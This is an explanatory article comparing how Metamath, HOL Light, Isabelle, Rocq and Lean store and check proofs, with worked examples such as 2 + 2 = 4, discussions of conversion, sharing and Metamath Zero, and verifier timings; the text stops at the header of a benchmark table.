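# Proof size and checking speed in Metamath, HOL Light, Isabelle, Rocq (Coq) and Lean

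## What a proof checker reads and what "checking time" measures

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematics in a formal language so that a computer can verify that each theorem follows from stated axioms. Metamath, HOL Light, Isabelle, Rocq (called Coq until 2025) and Lean are well-established examples. Each has a library of proved theorems, from some thousands to several hundred thousand, which new proofs cite. The systems differ sharply in what they keep on disk once a theorem is proved, and therefore in what a computer must do to verify it again. People call nearly all of that work "checking", so a checking time means little unless the reader knows which part was timed and on what machine.

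### One theorem, from source text to acceptance

The Lean text below proves that "A and B and A" is true if propositions A and B both have proofs. The example comes from Lean's tutorial chapter *Tactics*, with the names changed.

```
theorem sandwich (A B : Prop) (a : A) (b : B) : A ∧ B ∧ A := by
  apply And.intro
  exact a
  apply And.intro
  exact b
  exact a
```

The first line is the statement, which gives the name `a` to the assumed proof of A and `b` to the assumed proof of B. Everything after `by` is a proof script, source text that a person or an AI writes and the system must run to obtain a proof. Each line of the script calls a tactic, a program that searches for or constructs part of a proof. The first `apply And.intro` replaces the goal A ∧ B ∧ A with two smaller goals, A and B ∧ A, and `exact a` proves the first. The last three lines prove B ∧ A in the same way. These tactics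 do almost no searching, but others, such as `simp`, try one library fact after another until the goal simplifies.

Elaboration is the stage in which Lean runs the script and fills in whatever the author left out. For this theorem it produces the following expression.

```
fun (A B : Prop) (a : A) (b : B) =>
  @And.intro A (B ∧ A) a (@And.intro B A b a)
```

This is a proof object, which Lean and Rocq users usually call a "proof term". It is a complete record that a program can check without searching for missing steps. `And.intro` is a function that takes two propositions and a proof of each, and returns a proof of their conjunction. The script does not specify which propositions to pass to it, so they are filled in during elaboration. The tutorial also has a two-line script for the theorem that elaborates to the same term, so the length of a script is a poor guide to the size of its proof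 object.

The last step is checking by the kernel, the part of a proof system whose correctness is enough to guarantee that accepted theorems follow from the axioms. Lean's kernel computes that the inner `And.intro` proves B ∧ A, confirms that the outer one needs a proof of B ∧ A as its last argument, and computes that the whole expression proves A ∧ (B ∧ A). This matches the statement, so the theorem enters the library. If a faulty tactic had put `a` where `b` belongs, the kernel would have rejected the term for containing a proof of A where a proof of B was needed.

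Sometimes the kernel has to compute before two expressions match. Another example in the tutorial states that a function that returns 0 for every input, applied to y, equals 0. The proof is the single word `rfl`, roughly "both sides are the same", and the kernel has to apply the function to check it. Testing whether two expressions are equal by computation is called conversion, and both Rocq and Lean rely on it. Proof size also depends on how repeated expressions are stored. In the earlier example, B ∧ A occurs in the statement and again inside the proof. Storing it once and pointing to it afterwards is called sharing, which makes a large difference to size in a library with millions of repeated expressions.

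According to its language reference, Lean parses, elaborates and kernel-checks each command in a source file before moving to the next. At the end of the file, it writes the results to a compiled .olean file in the same layout they have in memory, so a later session can load them without running any script. The tactics and the elaborator can be large and have bugs, because the kernel rejects wrong terms. However, a badly written extension could in principle add an unchecked value to the environment, so a separate tool, lean4checker, runs everything in an .olean file through the kernel again.

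### Keep the proof, or keep only the theorem

A system with hundreds of thousands of lines of tactics is hard to trust as a whole. *HOL Light from the foundations* (Harrison, 2023) describes two ways to make reliability depend on a small amount of code. In the de Bruijn approach, named after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, the system generates proofs that a simple, separate checker can certify. In the LCF approach, every rule of reasoning reduces to primitive inferences inside a small kernel, and only kernel functions can create a theorem. Robin Milner and his collaborators devised the LCF approach in Edinburgh in the 1970s for a prover for Dana Scott's "Logic of Computable Functions", after which it is named.

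The small theorem shows how the LCF approach works. In HOL Light one can obtain it by evaluating, roughly, `CONJ (ASSUME A) (CONJ (ASSUME B) (ASSUME A))`. *Translating HOL-Light proofs to Coq* (Blanqui, 2024) lists ten kernel functions. One of them, `ASSUME`, turns a proposition p into the theorem "p, on the assumption p". `CONJ`, which joins two theorems, is outside the kernel. It has to make several kernel calls because the kernel's rules mention no logical symbol except equality, and HOL Light defines "and" in terms of equality. The result is a value of a protected type, `thm`, that contains only the assumptions A and B and the conclusion A ∧ B ∧ A. The only guarantee that the theorem was derived correctly is that the programming language prevents code outside the kernel from making a `thm`. After the evaluation, no record of the proof remains.

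An LCF system therefore uses no disk space for proofs, but a sceptic cannot take the theorem and verify it elsewhere. The sceptic must either rerun the script in the same system or change the kernel to record each inference, as Blanqui did.

If the proof object is stored, the sceptic can use an external checker, a separate program that rechecks proofs exported from a proof system. It reads an export file, which holds a library's definitions and proof objects. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing an external checker, describes the task as well within the reach of amateurs, though "not an afternoon project". The guide adds that the checker needs a parser for the export file and a pretty-printer to display statements, neither of which is part of the kernel. The pretty-printer matters because a user who cannot see which statement the checker accepted learns little from the result.

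Metamath is the purest example of the de Bruijn approach, while HOL Light and Isabelle follow the LCF approach. Rocq and Lean keep proof objects, which allows independent checking, but Harrison notes that Coq also used the LCF approach to some extent.

### The five systems and their libraries

Metamath, created by Norman Megill, has almost no logic built in. Each database states its own axioms, and a verifier's only operation is substitution. It replaces the variables in an earlier statement and compares the result with what the proof needs. According to Metamath's home page, its proofs include every step, whereas most other systems store commands such as "simp" or "blast" that make the computer find the steps again. An author may use search while writing a proof, but only the steps found go into the file. The main database, set.mm, is a text file of statements and proofs that starts from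 classical logic and Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory. Its proofs are in a compressed notation that tools can expand. When van der Vekens (2026) announced the milestone in March in *More than 50.000 theorems in set.mm*, Eric Schmidt replied with a program's count of 47,069 proved statements and 2,977 axioms and definitions, which exceed 50,000 only when added together. About a third of the numbered statements in the Metamath Proof Explorer's *Theorem List* are in "mathboxes", sections that belong to individual contributors.

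HOL Light is Harrison's system, written in the programming language OCaml. Its logic is classical higher-order logic over simple types. Every expression has a type, such as "number" or "function from numbers to truth values", and one can quantify over functions as well as numbers. The only files on disk are source files. Loading `hol.ml` runs the scripts of the base library, in which Blanqui counted 2,834 named theorems in 2024. The analysis library, Multivariate, adds 16,646 more.

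Isabelle is a framework for several logics, but nearly all its users work in Isabelle/HOL, whose logic is close to HOL Light's. It stores source files and saved images of the program's memory, which spare users from reloading a library, but by default it stores no proof objects. A few maintainers curate the bundled library. The much larger Archive of Formal Proofs, which Tobias Nipkow and Gerwin Klein founded in 2004, accepts submissions much as a journal does. Its *Statistics* page lists 1,024 entries, about 325,400 lemmas and about 5.42 million lines. Line counts vary by source. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) gives 4.8 million, while slides from EuroProofNet, a European research network, give 5.3 million for a time when the Archive held only 929 articles. *Growing Mathlib* also reports that about half of the articles verify particular algorithms, so the Archive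 is only partly a library of mathematics in the usual sense.

Rocq's logic is the calculus of inductive constructions, in which a type can depend on a value (for example, the type of arrays of length n), a proposition is a type, and a proof is an expression of that type. Compiled .vo files hold the definitions and proof objects. The standard library supplies basics such as natural numbers and lists. Baanen and colleagues count about 150,000 lines in Mathematical Components, the best-known library of algebra. The Rocq proofs of the four-colour theorem and the Feit–Thompson theorem are each of similar size. These are a small part of what Rocq users have written. Huch (2025), in *Size of Metamath/set.mm*, names Rocq among eight systems whose libraries exceed a million non-empty lines.

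Lean's logic is closely related to Rocq's. *The Lean Mathematical Library* (mathlib Community, 2020) lists the main additions, including an axiom of choice and quotient types, which let users treat equivalent objects as equal. Lean also treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal by definition. Its library, mathlib, had 140,000 lines in December 2019, excluding blank lines and comments. By November 2026 it had 2.358 million source lines. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) counts 254,173 human-written declarations by that date, combining theorems, definitions, instances and types. *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026) gives a larger total for August, 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, because it includes those Lean generates automatically.

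These totals can't be converted into one another. Huch, who was compiling a comparison of large libraries, conceded that lines of code are a weak measure because proofs differ so much in size between systems. In the same exchange, Mario Carneiro, a developer of Metamath tools, argued for counting set.mm in its compressed form, which he said comes closest to the amount a person typed. That seems a fair measure of human effort, but a checker's workload depends on the steps it performs, which neither line counts nor theorem counts measure.

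### Four jobs under one name

Rechecking a library means running a checker over proof objects that already exist. Checking a Metamath database is always rechecking in this sense, since the file contains nothing to search for. For Lean, an example is the Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, in which external checkers read an export file of mathlib (5.9 gigabytes and 112.1 million lines for Lean version 4.36.0) and accept or reject it without running any tactics. The result does not include the time the scripts took to produce those proofs.

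HOL Light has no such file to read. Its kernel checks inferences as the proof scripts run, and the scripts run again each time the library loads. This includes failed attempts, since a tactic may call the kernel many times before it fails. One of Blanqui's recordings of `hol.ml` had 8.5 million steps; simplifying the proofs and removing steps that no theorem used left 3.4 million. Loading time therefore includes the search for proofs and many inferences that no finished proof contains.

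Rebuilding a library means running all its proof scripts again, including elaboration. During a rebuild, the kernel of an LCF system replays the inferences in each proof, while the kernel of Rocq or Lean checks each new proof object. Maintainers rebuild because a change in one place can break scripts in another; the Archive of Formal Proofs continuously tests its entries against the current release of Isabelle. Much of the work in a rebuild happens outside the kernel. Baanen and colleagues describe how Lean searches mathlib's hierarchy of algebraic structures to fill in arguments that authors omit, and how this search slows down as the hierarchy grows. Reorganising the hierarchy can therefore shorten mathlib's build without making the kernel faster.

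A checker can also check one new proof against a library that has already been accepted. It loads the library without rechecking it and examines only the new proof, so the checking time depends mostly on that proof and on how quickly the library loads. A gate, meaning a program that accepts an AI's output only if the proof supplied with it passes a checker, can work this way. The gate has more to do if it receives a proof script, which needs elaboration first, than if it receives a finished proof object, which can go straight to the kernel. Lean's project news lists the June 2026 launch of Comparator, a tool that judges a submitted Lean proof by running it in a sandbox, exporting it and rechecking it independently.

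### Clocks

Even a single job can be measured in several ways. Mathlib's benchmarking server builds every change to the main version of the library, and Baanen and colleagues list three kinds of measurement from it, including wall-clock time and task-clock time. Wall-clock time is the wait from start to finish. Task-clock time, or processor time, adds up the work of all processor cores. A build that keeps 16 cores busy for 10 minutes takes 10 minutes of wall-clock time and 160 minutes of task-clock time. More cores reduce the wait only up to a point, because Lean can compile a file only after fully checking the files it imports, and some chains of imports are long.

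The remaining measure is the number of machine instructions executed. The mathlib maintainers use it for most of their benchmarks because it is steadier than wall-clock time, which varies with whatever else their servers are running. A bot reports changes of 5% or more. Instruction counts are good for detecting changes that slow the library down, but they do not convert into seconds at a fixed rate, because some instructions have to wait for data from memory.

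The time to recheck finished proofs is not directly comparable with the time to run proof scripts, which includes the search for proofs. In the Lean Kernel Arena, the external checker nano-lean rechecks the whole of mathlib in 63.0 seconds. HOL Light takes 74 seconds to run the scripts loaded by `hol.ml`, as Blanqui measured in 2024 on a machine with an Intel i9-13950HX processor and 64 gigabytes of memory. Dividing these times by Rothgang's count of 285,000 theorems for mathlib and Blanqui's count of 2,834 for HOL Light makes Lean appear to check theorems more than a hundred times as fast. A fair comparison would use the same clock and hardware to compare either HOL Light's loading time with a full rebuild of mathlib, or nano-lean's time with a recheck of recorded HOL Light proofs.

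## How each design trades proof size against work per step

Such timings differ partly because of clocks and hardware, and partly because the checkers do different kinds of work for each proof step. On a small theorem, a reader can count that work by hand. The theorem 2 + 2 = 4 is a convenient example because every system has it and replacing 2 with longer numbers shows how the work grows. It is not quite the same theorem in every system, since Metamath's main version is about complex numbers, while the usual versions in the others are about natural numbers, which need less groundwork.

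### Metamath: substitute and compare

Metamath Proof Explorer's *Theorem 2p2e4* (1999) has a ten-line proof. In the copy below, the second column names the definition, axiom or earlier theorem that justifies each line, followed by the numbers of the lines that line uses. The symbol ℂ stands for the set of complex numbers.

```
 1  df-2               2 = (1 + 1)
 2  oveq2i  (1)        (2 + 2) = (2 + (1 + 1))
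 3  df-4               4 = (3 + 1)
 4  df-3               3 = (2 + 1)
 5  oveq1i  (4)        (3 + 1) = ((2 + 1) + 1)
 6  2cn                2 ∈ ℂ
 7  ax-1cn             1 ∈ ℂ
 8  addassi (6, 7, 7)  ((2 + 1) + 1) = (2 + (1 + 1))
 9  3eqtri  (3, 5, 8)  4 = (2 + (1 + 1))
10  eqtr4i  (2, 9)     (2 + 2) = 4
```

Line 2 uses the theorem `oveq2i`, by which (C F A) = (C F B) follows from A = B for any operation F. The proof specifies the substitution: 2 for A, (1 + 1) for B, 2 for C and + for F. The verifier applies it to the hypothesis A = B, which gives 2 = (1 + 1), and compares the result symbol by symbol with line 1. It then applies the substitution to the conclusion, which gives line 2. Metamath's tutorial notes that choosing this substitution was the hard part of writing the proof. The verifier never has to choose a substitution, so it needs no matching algorithm.

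A Metamath file stores each substitution as a list of labels. Four labels build (1 + 1): one for each 1, one for +, and one for the rule that an operation applied to two objects gives an object. These labels also prove that the expression is well formed, so nobody can substitute a fragment with an unmatched bracket.

The verifier makes one more check when a theorem contains variables. The theorem `dtru` states that not every x equals y. Replacing x and y with the same variable would produce the false statement that not everything equals itself, so `dtru` carries a disjoint-variable condition on x and y. When a proof cites `dtru`, the verifier pairs every variable in the expression that replaces x with every variable in the expression that replaces y, and confirms that the theorem being proved declares each pair disjoint. The proof of 2 + 2 = 4 has no variables, so there is nothing to check.

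The ten lines contain 94 symbols, but the file instead stores labels from which the verifier rebuilds the lines. Written out in full, the proof is a list of 59 labels. Eleven are logical steps (line 7 counts twice because line 8 uses it twice), and the other 48 build expressions. This fits the tutorial's remark that the steps not shown on its web pages make up most of a proof on disk.

The 59 labels depend on earlier theorems, which the verifier must also have checked. *Trying to understand 2p2e4* (Anarcocap-socdem, 2024), a thread on the Metamath mailing list, reports the output of Metamath's counting command, which found 619 earlier theorems with 12,178 steps in all. That count takes the basic properties of complex numbers as axioms. An older count on Metamath's website includes the construction of the complex numbers from the axioms of set theory, and reaches 2,913 theorems and 26,323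 steps. A sceptic can use a Metamath tool to copy the 619 theorems into a separate file, then check that file with a Python verifier of about 690 lines.

### HOL Light and Isabelle: call the kernel for each inference

In HOL Light, a step is a call to one of the ten kernel functions that Blanqui lists. `REFL` produces t = t for any expression t. `TRANS` takes s = t and t = u and returns s = u, after checking that the two middle expressions agree. `MK_COMB` takes s = t and u = v and returns s(u) = t(v), and `ABS` turns two equal expressions into two equal functions. `EQ_MP` takes p = q and p and returns q, while `DEDUCT_ANTISYM_RULE` returns p = q when each follows from the other. `INST` and `INST_TYPE` substitute for variables and for types, `ASSUME` introduces an assumption, and `BETA` applies a function to its own variable. None of these functions performs a search, and each does so little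 that even renaming a bound variable takes several steps.

HOL Light's kernel has no function for addition, so HOL Light has to prove 2 + 2 = 4 by rewriting, as Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Fast, Verified Computation for HOL ITPs*. A number such as 2 is shorthand for a binary numeral built from 0 and the functions `Bit0 n`, which means 2n, and `Bit1 n`, which means 2n + 1. The least significant digit is on the outside, so 2 is `Bit0 (Bit1 0)`. The library contains a lemma for each combination of digits, and applying these lemmas one at a time gives the following calculation, where `Suc n` means n + 1.

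```
Bit0 (Bit1 0) + Bit0 (Bit1 0)
   = Bit0 (Bit1 0 + Bit1 0)
   = Bit0 (Bit0 (Suc (0 + 0)))
   = Bit0 (Bit0 (Suc 0))
   = Bit0 (Bit0 (Bit1 0))
```

Four rewrites are enough, but each needs several kernel calls. `INST` puts the right numbers into the lemma, `MK_COMB` extends the resulting equation to include the surrounding `Bit0` and `Suc`, and `TRANS` joins it to the previous equation. A tidy derivation by hand takes eleven calls: three of `INST`, two of `REFL`, three of `MK_COMB` and three of `TRANS`. At each stage, the real rewriting program also tries the expression against every pattern it has, then instantiates the lemma that fits and rebuilds the surrounding expression. Abrahamsson and colleagues attribute the slowness of computation in HOL Light, HOL4 and Isabelle/HOL to this work, and they address it by adding fast arithmetic to the kernel.

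HOL Light keeps only the finished theorem, which here contains twelve constants. Isabelle's kernel works in much the same way, with its own rules, but can also record the inferences. Berghofer's *Proof terms in Isabelle*, undated slides that cite work from 2006, shows the code. Every theorem value has a field for its derivation. To infer B from "A implies B" and A, for example, the kernel checks that the two copies of A agree, apart from the names of bound variables, and returns B. To record the inference, it adds one node that joins the derivations of the two inputs. Other rules take more work to record. To discharge an assumption, the kernel walks through the recorded proof and replaces each use of that assumption with a reference to it.

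These records are bulky because every rule includes the expressions it applies to. Berghofer shrinks them by omitting expressions that a checker can work out from context. The general problem of reconstructing missing expressions (higher-order unification) is undecidable, so he omits only what a restricted, decidable form of unification can recover. The largest proof in the slides, a fact about integer multiplication, shrinks from a size of 247,726 to 5,615, a factor of 44. Across all fifteen proofs listed, the saving is between 96% and 98%. However, the checker must solve equations between expressions before it can check the proof.

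### Rocq and Lean: infer a type, then compute

Morrison's *2 + 2 = 4* is a starter problem on a leaderboard for Lean proofs. Its informal solution is "By computation", and its formal solution can be one word.

```
theorem two_plus_two : (2 : Nat) + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

The proof object is `@rfl Nat 4`, which has three symbols. The kernel first infers its type, which is 4 = 4 because `rfl` applied to any value x proves x = x. The stated theorem is 2 + 2 = 4, so the kernel must then check by conversion whether 2 + 2 and 4 are the same.

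Lean and Rocq can calculate 2 + 2 by unfolding the definition of addition. Lean builds natural numbers from `zero` and `succ`, which adds one, and defines a + `zero` as a, and a + `succ` b as `succ` (a + b). Three unfoldings turn 2 + 2 into `succ` (2 + 1), then `succ` (`succ` (2 + 0)), then `succ` (`succ` 2), which is 4. Rocq's definition works through the first number instead of the second and takes the same number of unfoldings. Lean's kernel has a shortcut for arithmetic on numerals, so in practice it does the sum in one operation.

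Larger proof objects require many such comparisons, one for every argument of every function, as with `And.intro` earlier. Most finish immediately because the two types are already written identically. Isabelle's kernel also treats some differently written expressions as equal, such as a function applied to an argument and the function's body with the argument substituted in. But it does not unfold definitions or run recursive functions, so Isabelle has no counterpart to `rfl` for proving 2 + 2 = 4.

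### Longer numbers

The Metamath database also has a proof that 1000 + 2000 = 3000. According to Metamath Proof Explorer's *1kp2ke3k*, David Wheeler contributed it in 2016 as a counterexample to the logician Hao Wang, who had written that this theorem would be "forbiddingly long" in the primitive notation of set theory. The 18-line proof starts from 1 + 2 = 3 and applies the theorem `decadd` three times, once for each further digit. Each extra zero adds five lines: one use of `decadd`, two lines confirming that the shorter numbers are natural numbers, and two trivial equations.

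*Arithmetic in Metamath, Case Study* (Carneiro, 2015) shows how proof length grows with the size of the numbers involved. Metamath has no built-in numbers, and at the time its database defined only those up to 10. Writing a larger number as 1 + 1 + ... + 1 was impractical, since multiplying two numbers of size n that way takes on the order of n² operations. Carneiro instead wrote theorems for school arithmetic with digits and a program to apply them. He used base 4 because its multiplication table needed no number above 9. With this method, the number of proof steps is proportional to the number of digits for addition and to the square of the number of digits for multiplication.

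The table shows the counts for 2 + 2 = 4 alongside these growth rates. "Unary" refers to numbers built from `zero` and `succ`, without the arithmetic shortcut.

| System | Proof kept for 2 + 2 = 4 | Steps to check it | Steps to add two n-digit numbers | Steps to multiply them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metamath | 59 labels | 59 | about n | about n² |
| HOL Light | none | 11 or more | about n | about n² |
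| Rocq or Lean, unary | 3 symbols | 3 unfoldings | up to 10ⁿ | up to 10²ⁿ |
| Rocq or Lean, binary | 3 symbols | a few unfoldings | about n | about n² |

In Rocq and Lean the proof stays at three symbols, plus the digits of the answer, however long the calculation. Metamath's proof grows with the calculation because it records every step. How numbers are written matters more than which system is used. Carneiro's hardest example was a proof that 4001 is prime, which involves products of numbers up to about 4,000. A number of that size has six digits in base 4, so multiplying two of them takes 36 single-digit multiplications, compared with about 16 million steps in unary.

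An explicit proof can omit the search that led to the answer. To show that 11 is not divisible by 2 or 3, a Metamath proof supplies the equations 11 = 2·5 + 1 and 11 = 3·3 + 2, so the verifier never performs a division. Carneiro compares this to a machine that can guess the right answer and only has to confirm it. Better mathematics can also shorten a proof. Carneiro needed the prime 4001 to prove Bertrand's postulate, which states that there is always a prime between n and 2n, because the standard proof covers only n above 4,000 and uses a list of primes for smaller n. He later found a sharper argument by Shigenori Tochiori that works from 64 upwards, and the database's proof no longer needed the large primes.

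### Why one cost is predictable and the other is not

Checking a Metamath proof takes time nearly proportional to its length, because the verifier works through the labels in order without backtracking. Carneiro adds that this requires the statements of all the theorems to fit in memory. He also points out that a verifier could work out the substitutions itself, which would make the file smaller but require slower, more sophisticated algorithms. Metamath stores the substitutions to avoid running those algorithms.

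The weakness of this approach is that proofs can be very long. Carneiro raised the case of Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, which includes heavy computation. He answered that Metamath theorems could imitate a processor's arithmetic unit, so a proof could follow any program step by step. The proof's length would be proportional to the program's running time, with what he called a "ridiculously large constant". So an explicit proof need not grow faster than the computation it replaces, but someone has to write out and store every step.

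Conversion avoids that storage because the proof object leaves out the intermediate steps, but it also leaves out the order in which to do them. Suppose a kernel has to decide whether (10 + 10)! equals 20!. If it compares the arguments first, it needs only eleven unfoldings to find that 10 + 10 is 20 and finish. If it unfolds the factorials first, it tries to compute 20! twice, and in unary 20! has more than 2 × 10¹⁸ successors.

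Burnham (2021), in *Export format*, a discussion among Lean developers, asked whether an external checker needs the hints that Lean stores with each definition about when to unfold it. According to a comment in Lean's source code, the hints affected only performance. Carneiro replied that every order of unfolding reaches the same answer in principle, but that the difference in time "can be more than the age of the universe". He expected most proofs to be unaffected, but thought that in a library the size of mathlib, a checker without the hints would meet enough bad cases to run for over 100 times as long as Lean and then time out.

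Hints cannot help when every way of checking a proof takes many steps. Suppose `isEven` is a program that tests whether a number is even. The single word `rfl` is a correct proof that `isEven` returns "true" for 2^(2^(2^(2^2))), but to check it, a kernel that computes in unary has to count to 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, a number with almost 20,000 digits. Built-in binary arithmetic makes this case easy, since the number fits in about 8 kilobytes. But adding one more 2 at the top of the tower gives a number too long for any computer to store, and the proof is still one word. Conversion always finishes in principle, but the length of a proof gives no useful limit on how long conversion takes.

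Such proofs are rare in real libraries because a proof enters a library only after a kernel has finished checking it. Authors can also avoid them. In any of the five systems, a short proof that all positive powers of 2 are even settles the example without computing anything. The risk arises with a proof from an unknown source, because a timeout doesn't show whether the proof is wrong or just slow to check.

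One could remove the uncertainty by storing the kernel's steps alongside each Lean proof. In the same discussion, Chris Bailey, who wrote the external checker nanoda, described a plan to do this. He saw many advantages in it, but said that the work was unfinished and that the proofs became extremely long.

### What happens when sharing is lost

The claim that explicit checking takes linear time assumes that each line stays short. Take a theorem that infers "P and P" from P, and apply it 30 times, each time to the previous result. The proof has 30 steps, but each formula is about twice as long as the one before, and the last has more than four billion symbols. A verifier that writes formulas out as strings can therefore run out of memory on a very short proof. If it instead stores each formula once and lets the next one point to it twice, the whole proof needs only 31 stored items, one for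 P and one for each step.

The same thing can happen to pieces of a proof. In the proof of 1000 + 2000 = 3000, line 3 proves that 10 is a natural number, and two later lines use that result. Referring back to line 3 adds almost nothing to the proof's size. Without such references, a format would have to repeat the argument for each use. For longer numbers, each of these arguments contains the previous one, so the proof would grow with the square of the number of digits instead of in proportion to it. In proofs with more reuse, the growth is exponential. Carneiro warned Burnham that a file format for exporting Lean proofs has to support references back to earlier expressions, "or else you can get exponential blowup".

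Reusing theorems is the most important form of sharing. Anarcocap-socdem's counting command showed that the proof of 2 + 2 = 4 would grow from 12,178 steps to about 5.9 × 10¹², roughly 480 million times as many, if every use of a theorem repeated its proof in full, down to the axioms. Metamath's website puts the expanded proof at 7.4 × 10²⁸ steps when the construction of the complex numbers is included. Carneiro explained in the thread that if theorem 2 uses theorem 1 twice, theorem 3 uses theorem 2 twice, and so on, the count doubles at every level. The Metamath tool calculates these totals without writing the steps out. Another contributor, Gino Giotto, warned that expanding the proof could take the program months and would probably crash it.

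Wang was pessimistic about proving 1000 + 2000 = 3000 because he imagined the expanded proof. Megill replied that nobody has to prove the same lemma twice. In his account, a hierarchy of theorems and definitions lets the number of written symbols grow linearly while the number of primitive steps they represent grows exponentially.

### Metamath Zero: the explicit design carried furthest

Carneiro (2019), in *Metamath Zero*, redesigned Metamath around these two lessons, which he put as "avoid search" and "don't repeat yourself". His larger aim was a verifier small enough that its machine code could be proved correct. A user gives the verifier a readable text file containing the axioms and the statements to prove, and a binary file containing the proofs. The verifier treats the proof file as potentially malicious. Carneiro's example is an open competition to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, where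 some entrants might act in bad faith or send gigabytes of machine-generated proof.

The binary file is laid out so that the verifier can use it without converting it first. It begins with tables of symbols and theorem statements. Proofs refer to an entry by its position in the table, not by name, so looking up a theorem takes a single memory access. The names are at the end of the file, and the verifier reads them only to report an error. It goes through the proofs once, in order, and keeps a counter of the theorems it has verified. A proof can cite only theorems below the counter, which rules out circular arguments.

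Metamath Zero stores expressions as a graph in which each distinct expression appears once. This saves space even in the ten-line proof of 2 + 2 = 4, which has 94 symbols but only 22 distinct expressions: six basic ones, such as 2 and +, six compound ones, such as (1 + 1), and the ten statements.

The proof is a program for a simple machine with a stack and a heap. The stack is a pile of items that instructions work on from the top, and the heap is a numbered list of items to reuse. `Ref` copies an item from the heap to the stack, `Term` combines the top few stack items into a new expression, `Save` adds the top stack item to the heap, and `Thm` applies a theorem.

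Line 2 of the proof shows how `Thm` works. Before it runs, earlier instructions have put three things on the stack: the proved statement 2 = (1 + 1), the four expressions that replace the letters in `oveq2i`, and the conclusion (2 + 2) = (2 + (1 + 1)). Metamath's verifier would construct that conclusion by substitution. Here the proof supplies it, and the verifier checks it by running a short list of instructions stored with `oveq2i`. These confirm that the conclusion is an equation, that its left side is an operation whose first part is the expression chosen for C, and so on. They then take the proved statement from the stack and check it against A = B in the same way. The list for `oveq2i` has thirteen instructions, however long the expression that replaces C is. Since each expression is stored only once, the verifier can test whether two are equal by comparing their memory addresses. A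 file fails the check if it builds the same expression twice and then needs the copies to be equal.

Metamath Zero also has a form of conversion because, unlike Metamath, it treats definitions as abbreviations that a proof can unfold. The proof file contains an instruction for each unfolding, and others that save the result for later use. Unlike Lean's checker, the verifier therefore doesn't have to choose when to unfold definitions or find an efficient way to do it.

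Carneiro made the disjointness check fast by storing a list of variables with each expression. Logic requires the check to consider only free variables, but it uses bound ones too because the full list is faster to compute. As a result, it rejects some harmless substitutions, and a proof that needs one must first rename variables in a few extra steps. Carneiro accepted longer proofs in those cases because the verifier does more work applying theorems than on any other task, and most applications need no renaming.

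Another simplification in Metamath Zero gives up some of Metamath's compression. A Metamath theorem about x and y with no disjointness condition also covers the case where both are the same variable. Metamath Zero always treats differently named variables like these as distinct, so its translator sometimes must split one theorem into two. The number of copies could in theory grow exponentially with the number of variables, but Carneiro found that people hardly ever write theorems that need splitting.

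He also found that storing more does not always make checking faster. An earlier version of the format stored the lists of variables in the file so that the verifier didn't have to compute them. The lists were so large that the time spent reading them could cancel the time saved, so he removed them. The verifier now needs less than a megabyte of working memory, even for the largest proofs in set.mm.

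Checking time is still not strictly linear. The verifier traverses a theorem's statement each time the theorem is used, so the upper bound on checking time is the length of the proof multiplied by the length of the longest statement. To reach this bound, Carneiro had to construct a theorem whose statement contains a very large unary number and a proof that uses the theorem repeatedly for no purpose. He expects linear time on ordinary libraries, and his verifier checked a translation of set.mm in about 195 milliseconds on one core of a 3.9 GHz Intel processor.

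Metamath Zero does the search before checking, when the proof is compiled. Users write proofs in MM1, a more convenient language with tactics, and a compiler works out the substitutions, merges duplicate expressions and writes the binary file. For Carneiro's library of about 1,000 theorems of basic arithmetic and logic, compiling took 306 milliseconds and verifying took 2 milliseconds.

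## Metamath: many verifiers timed on one library

Metamath Zero checked set.mm in 195 milliseconds, one of many timings for that library. In 2019 Carneiro knew of 17 Metamath verifiers, written in almost as many programming languages. When several of them check the same file, any difference in time comes from the programs and the machines, because the proofs are the same.

For safety, the Metamath project rechecks set.mm with five verifiers before accepting any change, according to Metamath's *How are the databases verified?* page. The verifiers are by different authors and are written in C, C++, Rust, Java and Python. A bug in one of them would let a false theorem through only if the other four also accepted the theorem.

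### The file and its compressed proofs

Of the 246,644 statements in set.mm, 47,069 are theorems, according to the March 2026 count that Eric Schmidt posted in reply to van der Vekens. Most of the others declare variables, state hypotheses or mark where a group of hypotheses begins and ends. The file was 34 megabytes and 590,000 lines long when Carneiro translated it in 2019. A sample run on Wasmer, a site that distributes programs for web browsers, shows the August 2021 version of metamath.exe reading a 42.9-megabyte copy.

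It would be much larger without the compressed proof format. The 59-label proof of 2 + 2 = 4 from the previous section looks like this when compressed:

```
( c2 caddc co c1 c4 df-2 oveq2i c3 df-4 df-3 oveq1i
  2cn ax-1cn addassi 3eqtri eqtr4i )
AABCADDBCZBCZEAQABFGEHDBCADBCZDBCRIHSDBJKADDLMMNOP
```

The brackets list the 16 different labels in the proof, and the letters A to P stand for them in order. A is the number 2, B is +, C is the rule that an operation applied to two objects gives an object, and D is the number 1. The verifier works through the letters with a stack. `DDBC` puts 1, 1 and + on the stack, then replaces them with (1 + 1). The letter Z saves the top item on the stack without removing it, and the next free letter, here Q, then refers to the saved item. The proof reuses (1 + 1) in `AQABFG`, the six letters that prove line 2. The other two Zs save (2 + (1 + 1)) as R and (2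 + 1) as S.

With this notation the proof has 47 steps and three Zs, and takes 137 characters instead of 248. If a theorem has variables or hypotheses of its own, the first letters stand for those. The single letters A to T cover the first twenty items, and later items need two or more letters.

Z can save a proved formula as easily as an expression, so the format also avoids repeating whole arguments. In *What does Z mean in compressed proofs?*, White (2022), who was writing a new verifier, asked whether it should skip the saved steps the second time. Carneiro replied that it should reuse the saved result, since expanding the proof first is far more wasteful. Another contributor, Benoit, had made the Python verifier four times as fast by checking compressed proofs directly.

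Citing earlier theorems saves far more than Z does. *Mathematical Knowledge Bases as Grammar-Compressed Proof Terms* (Wernhard and Zombori, 2025) treats the entire Metamath library as a grammar that compresses a set of huge proof trees.

### The 2025 benchmarks

The most complete recent timings come from a Docker container, which packages programs with the operating system files they need. Its maintainer, Bartlett, ran six verifiers ten times each in October and posted the averages in *metamath-docker and profiling checkmm.cpp* (2025). Bartlett's *checkmm.cpp* (2025) gives a similar set of timings for September. Bartlett doesn't name the processor in either message.

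| Verifier | Language | Wall-clock time, September 2025 | Wall-clock time, October 2025 | Processor time, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
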